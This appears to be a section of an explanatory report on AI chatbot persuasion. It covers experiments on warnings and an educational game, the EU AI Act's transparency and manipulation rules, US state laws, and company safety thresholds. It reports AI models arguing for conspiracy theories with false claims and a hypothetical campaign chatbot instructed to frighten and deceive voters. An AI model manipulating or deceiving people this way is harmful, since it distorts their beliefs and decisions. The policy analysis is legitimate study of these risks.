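A general warning about AI halved persuasion in the American study, while a prominent AI label had no effect in the British one. The content of the notices can explain the difference. The British label only identified the chatbot as an AI, whereas the American warning said that it might have a motive and might be leaving things out, which gave people a reason to read its arguments differently.

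More surprisingly, naming the chatbot's side had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Perhaps users can work out the side themselves after a message or two, once the warning has prompted them to look. A resident who has just read that chatbots can be one-sided would soon notice that every answer favours the tram.

People who receive no warning also notice that the chatbot is trying to persuade them, but noticing seems to help them less. After the conversation in the British experiment, the group without a notice leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them (about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7). Perhaps they realised it too late, after they had accepted most of the arguments. A warning beforehand lets people object as they read.

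The estimated difference between the general and specific warnings is also imprecise. The published figures imply a margin of error of about three points either way, almost as large as the effect of either warning. Nobody has yet compared a general warning with the full instructions in the same experiment. If answers varied as much as they did in Britain, an experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a two-point difference between the notices.

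If revealing a chatbot's instructions and issuing a general warning turn out to be equally protective, they would still differ in who can provide them. Only the operator, or someone else with access to the system prompt, can reveal the instructions. A school, a phone company or an election authority can issue a general warning without the operator's help.

### Teaching people how models are trained

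A longer way to prepare users is to explain how language models learn to write as they do. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which the player acts as a model in training. Players first predict the next word in a text, then answer questions by imitating examples, and finally choose which of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward. Wrong answers raise a displayed error score. During the game, players also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

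The researchers randomly assigned people in the US to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and analysed the results for 274 of them. Each participant then used a chatbot that did one of three things: asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried by any means to get money from them for no particular cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting some as "featured". The researchers counted persuasion as successful if the participant agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel.

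Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who watched the video (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). The share persuaded fell by less than 42%. If half of the people who watched the video gave in, for example, about 37% of the players would have. The confidence interval runs from a very large effect to almost none. Participants also knew that the payments were imaginary.

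Compared with the video, the game raised players' scores on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI from 51.4 to 55.2, on a scale from 10 to 70. But people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, so better understanding, at least as the questionnaire measured it, does not explain the result. The game may have worked mainly as a long warning, since it showed players that models can persuade and manipulate. If so, Orchinik and Rand's warning of a few sentences might have much of the same effect in far less time, though the two studies measured different outcomes. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model that reads the conversation as it happens and privately alerts the user to manipulation.

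### What the law requires

The main European rule, Article 50 of the EU AI Act, requires the notice that had no effect on persuasion. It has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers of chatbots must ensure that people learn they are dealing with an AI, clearly and no later than the first interaction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The duty does not apply where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. Nearly everyone in the unlabelled British group knew this, so a chatbot like theirs might not need a label.

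The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the rule but do not bind the courts. They present the notice as a way to help people judge how much to trust a system. The notice must make clear that the system is artificial, and a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. An unlawful use of AI remains unlawful even with a correct notice.

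The guidelines also require AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as managing correspondence or making bookings, to disclose whom they are acting for. If a campaign's texting chatbot counts as an agent, voters would learn who is behind it and could guess its aim. But this may not protect them much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr framed every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. If participants took that in before they started, they already knew whom the chatbot worked for, and the fuller notice still made a large difference.

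Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest a different EU law as a model, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to be recognisable as such and to name their sponsor. An advertiser that uses personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. They say the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. A tram campaign in an EU city might therefore have to explain more in a targeted advertisement than in a half-hour chatbot conversation with the same voter.

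American campaigns face fewer rules about chatbots than about fake videos. By July 2026, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, as Jenkins reports in *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections* (2026), but most have no disclosure rule for AI texts. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms*, campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell voters in the first message that they are texting with an AI.

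Both laws look narrower than that as written. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* lists text among the material it covers, but Digital Policy Alert's *Mandating disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence in political communications* says it applies to content that uses AI to impersonate a human. A text message from a self-described digital assistant may not count as impersonation.

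California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online to influence a vote, but only if the user intends to mislead people about its being a bot in order to deceive them about the content of the message. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) reports that the law defines a bot as an automated online account, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers text messages. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* describes a bill to cover anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person. That bill stalled in committee in August 2025. LegiList's *A 4729* (2026) shows that a New Jersey bill to set a disclosure rule for chatbots that give election information was still in committee in May.

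These state rules concern whether voters know they are dealing with AI, but none requires a campaign to reveal its instructions to the chatbot. When asked in a demonstration for CBS News whether it was a campaign worker, a vendor's bot called itself a digital assistant created to help share information. Even if voters understand that this means an AI, they are unlikely to gather from "share information" that it may also be trying to win their vote.

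### Does a warning also weaken honest arguments?

In the British experiment, fact-checking models rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims accurate. The full notice therefore weakened persuasion that relied largely on accurate information.

Some of that loss may be desirable, since one-sided facts deserve less weight even when they are true. But the policy questions had no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether participants discounted the arguments too much or too little.

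LLMimic raises the same concern. Its players gave in less often than the video group both to the charity and to the chatbot that asked for money and offered nothing in return. The groups for each situation were too small to compare reliably, but there is no sign that the game protected people only against the dishonest request. Orchinik and Rand's finding on trust is somewhat reassuring, since a warning did not turn people against AI in general, but they did not test whether warned people would still believe an honest chatbot that corrected a false belief.

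Suppose an honest chatbot moves people 12 points towards the truth, a dishonest one moves them 12 points away from it, and a warning halves both effects. If nine conversations in ten are with the honest chatbot, people gain 9.6 points on average without the warning (0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12) and only 4.8 with it. The warning would leave these people worse informed on average, even though it halves the dishonest chatbot's effect.

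This is a reason to put warnings on chatbots that have a side to argue, and to be more careful about putting them on every assistant. Researchers could test warnings better by randomly assigning both the warning and the chatbot's honesty, using questions with known answers, and measuring whether people end up closer to the truth.

### Repeated notices and dishonest operators

All three studies measured persuasion soon after a single warning or lesson. Someone who sees the same notice every day may stop reading it, a problem the European Commission guidelines call "banner blindness". Even within one short survey, a fifth of the British participants who had seen the chatbot's instructions did not correctly recall the disclosure at the end, despite the ten-second wait and the banner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who took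 it in, assuming it had no effect on the others.

Researchers could show people the notice before each of many conversations over several weeks and measure whether it still halves the effect at the end. They could also vary how often it appears, because a rare notice may stay effective for longer. The game's benefit might last longer than the notice's, since players learn something they can apply elsewhere, but Fan and colleagues did not follow up with them.

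A more basic weakness of intent disclosure is that the operator writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the chatbot's real instructions, but a dishonest campaign could publish harmless instructions and run different ones. Even the real instructions may reveal little if the operator has trained the aim into the model instead of writing it down. The researchers therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor would need the operator's records as well as the published notice, and would have to keep checking in case the instructions changed.

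Disclosure also puts honest operators at a disadvantage, since people judged the campaign more harshly once they knew its instructions. If disclosure were voluntary, that disadvantage would fall on the campaigns that cause least concern. It might even help the others, if users came to assume that a chatbot without a notice had nothing to disclose. A legal duty to disclose would at least put every law-abiding campaign in the same position, and the general warning could still be used for campaigns that ignore the law.

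### Would warned users leave?

Campaign professionals seem to worry more that voters will never reply to a labelled chatbot than that they will argue with it. When a federal agency proposed disclaimers on AI-written campaign texts, a trade association of political consultants objected that the disclaimers could put voters off before they heard the message (AAPC, *October 17 2024 advocacy news*, 2024). The experiments provide little evidence about this because participants had to exchange at least two or three rounds of messages.

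The little evidence they offer points in both directions. Of the 1,025 British participants who reached a card, ten assigned to see the instructions and five assigned to see only the label quit before starting the chat. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of people dropped out without a warning, 10.3% with the general warning and 11.6% with the specific one. These differences are small enough to be chance. The British participants who stayed wrote an average of 3.4 messages when they knew the chatbot's aim and 3.0 without a notice, perhaps because they had more to object to when they knew.

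Outside an experiment, users can freely leave the conversation. If a notice makes some users leave and also makes the chatbot less persuasive to those who stay, the two reductions multiply. Suppose telling voters the chatbot's aim halved both the number who reply and the effect on those who do. The average effect on everyone texted would fall to a quarter of its previous size, and the earlier estimate of 16 changed voting intentions for Ace Parsi's campaign would fall to four. The effect would fall by less if the voters who left would have resisted persuasion anyway.

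A voter who reads a campaign chatbot's notice and closes the conversation is using her most reliable protection against persuasion. She loses more by leaving when a chatbot offers something she needs, such as correct information about a vaccine. A campaign or health service could measure both outcomes by randomly assigning people to a first message with no notice, an AI label or a plain statement of the chatbot's aim, then surveying everyone it contacted, including those who never replied.

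## Legal bans and company safety thresholds for manipulation

Disclosure rules rely on people to protect themselves, but other rules forbid manipulation or commit developers to hold back models that are too good at it. The strictest is Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since February 2025 and covers companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

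### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans an AI system only if it meets all of several conditions. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* add that a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The guidelines, which don't bind the courts, also advise reading the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

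Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, like an image flashed too briefly to notice. The Commission's examples include drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, which a chatbot could do in plain text. Manipulative techniques exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation in ways that undermine free choice. The ban does not require intent to harm, and it can cover a model that learned such techniques in training without its developer wanting it to. It can also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, so manipulation under the law need not be hidden.

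Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission would usually excuse a model's unintended errors if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but not if the system is meant for sensitive areas such as elections. A campaign therefore could not easily blame its chatbot's false claims on the technology.

To decide whether a technique impairs people's decisions, authorities consider its likely effect on an average member of the targeted group. The Commission borrows this test from consumer law, where the average consumer is someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. If a system tailors its manipulation to individuals, authorities may consider the effect on those individuals instead. Under consumer law, a trader can also mislead people with accurate information by presenting it in a distorting way, so in principle Article 5 could apply to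 a chatbot that misleads people with selected facts.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities weigh how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In the Commission's examples, the ban would cover a wellness chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack, even if its provider meant well. It would not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

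### The tram campaign before a regulator

Suppose the tram campaign instructs its chatbot to frighten residents about road accidents and to tell them, falsely, that the tax will lapse after two years. Over a month, 10,000 residents who oppose the tram talk to the chatbot, and 800 of them change their minds. Judging by a comparison group, 300 would have done so anyway.

The technique would be the easiest part to prove, because the system prompt and the transcripts would show it. The campaign could not avoid the ban by running an open-weight model, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

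The effect on decisions is harder to prove. If the chatbot put nobody off the tram, it changed about 500 minds, but no one can tell which of the 800 they were. The campaign would point out that 92% of the opponents it talked to still oppose the tram, and argue that the average resident saw through the chatbot. This would not settle the case, because the average-person test is a judgement about a typical reaction, with no set percentage. But the regulator would have to explain why a reasonably careful resident would fall for something that most residents did not.

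The figure of 500 also includes people the chatbot persuaded with honest arguments, but Article 5 requires a link to the banned technique. Earlier experiments would help the defence. In the DeepMind policy studies, the share of people who changed their minds was only about 3.5 percentage points higher when the model was told to manipulate them than when it was given a hidden goal, and that difference could have been due to chance. In the levers study, telling a model to invent things did not make it more persuasive.

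A regulator could test the link by randomly assigning volunteers to the campaign's chatbot or to a copy without the false claim and the scare tactics. If the copy changed the minds of 46% of users and the original changed 49.5%, the experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. However, the Commission does not require proof that a distortion has already happened. Good evidence that the technique is capable of causing one can be enough, and a system prompt instructing the chatbot to deceive is strong evidence of the campaign's aim.

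The case would probably fail on the harm requirement. If the tax costs a household €60 a year, a resident who votes for it under a false impression has not suffered significant financial harm, and a misinformed vote is not one of the main types of harm in the guidelines. The Commission also considers wider harm to society and the number of people affected, but it still expects the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. Turning 500 opponents into supporters shifts the margin by 1,000 votes, which could decide the result without clearly breaching Article 5.

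The case would be much stronger if the chatbot frightened a pensioner into giving the campaign €5,000 of her savings. Her loss would count even if thousands of others had dismissed the chatbot. If the campaign had targeted older people because they were easier to confuse, Article 5(1)(b) could also apply. It bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it does not require proof that the technique appreciably impaired an informed decision. Loneliness alone is not on that list, although a regulator could still consider it under the general ban.

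A chatbot's legality therefore depends partly on how users respond. If it tries to manipulate people who reliably see through it, significant harm is unlikely and the ban does not apply. That is defensible for a law with such heavy fines, but the attempt goes unpunished, and the campaign could try the same instructions on a less wary audience.

### What developers must assess under the Code of Practice

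Article 5 covers particular systems and uses. The Act also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act by other means. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

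The Code requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or messages tailored to individuals to strategically distort what large numbers of people, or a few powerful decision-makers, believe or do. This is broader than Article 5 because honest persuasion could contribute to the risk, but narrower because a chatbot that ruined a few private individuals might not count.

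Before release, a signatory must work out how its model could cause this harm, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. It must also divide the risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and explain which tiers are acceptable. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. It must send the EU's AI Office a report of the results, including the system prompt and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

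The Code requires testers to try as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a plausible wrongdoer would, and to match how people are expected to use the model. Tests must also have external validity, meaning their results should hold outside the test. An experiment that pays people to keep talking to a chatbot has weak external validity. But the Code lets developers choose among methods that include simulations and studies with people, and it does not require a test in which people are free to leave.

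Time is another obstacle. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Kalla's field experiment on covert persuasion took eight weeks, about twice as long. Signatories must also monitor their models after release, using methods such as user feedback, privacy-preserving analysis of logs and outside research. They could use monitoring to see whether people question a model or leave the conversation, but they would still need a comparison group to measure the model's persuasive effect.

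Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless the developer can show that it is no riskier than one already judged safe. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This matters for manipulation because a model that refuses to persuade in an ordinary test may persuade once someone removes its safeguards.

Developers still set the tiers themselves. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised an earlier draft for giving developers considerable room to decide whether a model had met the threshold for election manipulation. The final Code requires them to justify their choices, but it gives no figure for how many people a model may sway, or by how much.

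Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to check those choices. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore act on a poor assessment of manipulation without first finding a user who was harmed.

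### Google's threshold

Companies also set their own limits. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind added this level in September 2025 and still describes it as exploratory.

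Google DeepMind tests models against an alert threshold meant to warn it before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company analyses the risk and plans a response, which may include safety training, monitoring and action against accounts. If it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, it may instead adjust the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test proves too sensitive, but it also lets the company move a limit after a model has crossed it.

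In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the framework's critical level for manipulation. The evidence came from experiments like those described earlier. Kowal and colleagues found that the same model would try to persuade people of almost anything, including clearly harmful acts. A model can be very willing to persuade people to do terrible things and still fall below the critical level, because that level concerns how far the model could change people and the consequences, while Kowal and colleagues counted attempts.

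The threshold also leaves out a wide range of less severe harm. For chemical and biological weapons, Google DeepMind tracks a lower level at which harm would be significant but not severe, but it has no such level for manipulation. Even when a model reaches the critical level, the company may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less protected, in which case releasing one more would add little risk. Several companies' models can already out-persuade human experts, so this reasoning could justify releasing a very persuasive model.

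Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation level, because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and because of "the viability of social defenses". These defences presumably include people's own ability to recognise and resist manipulation. Experiments on warnings give this some support, since warned users moved only about half as far as unwarned users. But users rarely ask a chatbot for evidence, and they are least able to defend themselves when they do not know that anyone is trying to influence them.

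xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, so Google is not alone in treating it as a dangerous capability.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, from 2023 until April 2025. It then removed the category, saying that the framework covers only certain kinds of severe harm and that persuasion was not one of them. The revised framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

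A fair argument for this decision is that a chatbot that shifts opinions by ten points, with much of the effect gone in a month, is a poor fit for a policy about mass casualties. But usage rules depend on the company catching customers who break them, which usually happens after people have read the messages. Removing the category also ended OpenAI's commitment under the framework to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it. The Code has since restored part of that duty for models sold in the EU by requiring signatories to assess harmful manipulation even if their own policies don't.

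A company that sets no threshold for manipulation does not necessarily have a more compliant model. In the experiment on conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory, while Gemini 3 Pro usually complied. Companies decide separately whether to train a model to refuse and whether to set a threshold for its abilities.

Anthropic's rules concentrate on methods and uses. Its usage policy forbids influence operations, and a revision that took effect in September 2025 replaced a broad ban on campaign material with narrower bans on deceptive political uses and on targeting voters. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic instructs them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses. The October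 2024 version of Anthropic's policy on severe risks acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but made no commitment about them, because the company thought the capability was not yet understood well enough.

This is close to the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, but a written principle does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In the conspiracy experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 usually argued for the theories when told to, often with false claims.

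### Judging the method or the result

These rules need different kinds of evidence because they limit different things.

| Rule | What it limits | Evidence needed about real audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | A technique, if it has a harmful aim or effect on decisions and significant harm is likely | That the technique could change decisions and would probably cause significant harm |
| Code of Practice | The risk of an effect on large populations or powerful people | Enough to support a risk estimate, by methods the developer chooses |
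| Google's manipulation threshold | The capacity for a severe effect | How far conversations change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI's rules since April 2025 | Uses, such as campaigning and influence operations | None, though investigators need evidence of who is using the model and why |
| Anthropic's usage policy and constitution | Uses and techniques | None, since transcripts and account records can show a breach |

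None of them bans intent to persuade in itself. Intent matters mainly as evidence, for example when a system prompt shows what a campaign was meant to do.

The best argument for judging manipulation by its results is that methods are a poor guide to harm. A detector of manipulative cues might flag a chatbot that appeals to fear when urging people to leave their homes before a flood, but a rule about outcomes would allow it because the warning makes people safer. In the DeepMind studies, more manipulative cues often did not increase influence, so a company could work hard to remove guilt trips without making its model less persuasive.

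But an outcome depends on the audience as well as the chatbot. The same instructions might be harmless in a city where people distrust the campaign but harmful elsewhere, so an operator could not know in advance whether it was complying. Regulators would also have to decide whose outcomes count. Few people who see a campaign's chatbot talk to it, so its average effect might exceed a limit if the regulator counted only users, but not if it counted everyone who saw the chatbot.

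Rules about process avoid that problem because the text is the same whoever reads it. A developer can check thousands of simulated conversations before release without exposing anyone to harm. Such rules also protect the minority who are easy to deceive, whose losses an average would hide. Under these rules, manipulation is wrong even when it fails, which matches the idea that it damages a person's reasoning regardless of the outcome.

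Process rules are hard to apply when people disagree about where manipulation begins. In the DeepMind studies, the labels from the model used to detect manipulative cues often differed from people's judgments in difficult cases, so they would be too unreliable to justify a large fine. A process rule works better for conduct that is easier to establish, such as inventing evidence, posing as a relative or instructing a model to hide its aim. An operator can also avoid these without giving up honest argument.

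It makes sense to use process rules to decide what a developer may release and what an operator may instruct, and to require evidence of outcomes only for the heaviest penalties. The Code could support this if developers used the monitoring it already requires to run small randomised comparisons, with users' consent, between versions of a model that differ in one technique. Regulators would then have better evidence about which techniques change decisions when people are free to question the chatbot or leave. A campaign that runs its own copy of an open model would not have to do this monitoring, so a regulator would still have to obtain the campaign's system prompt and transcripts to build a case under Article 5.
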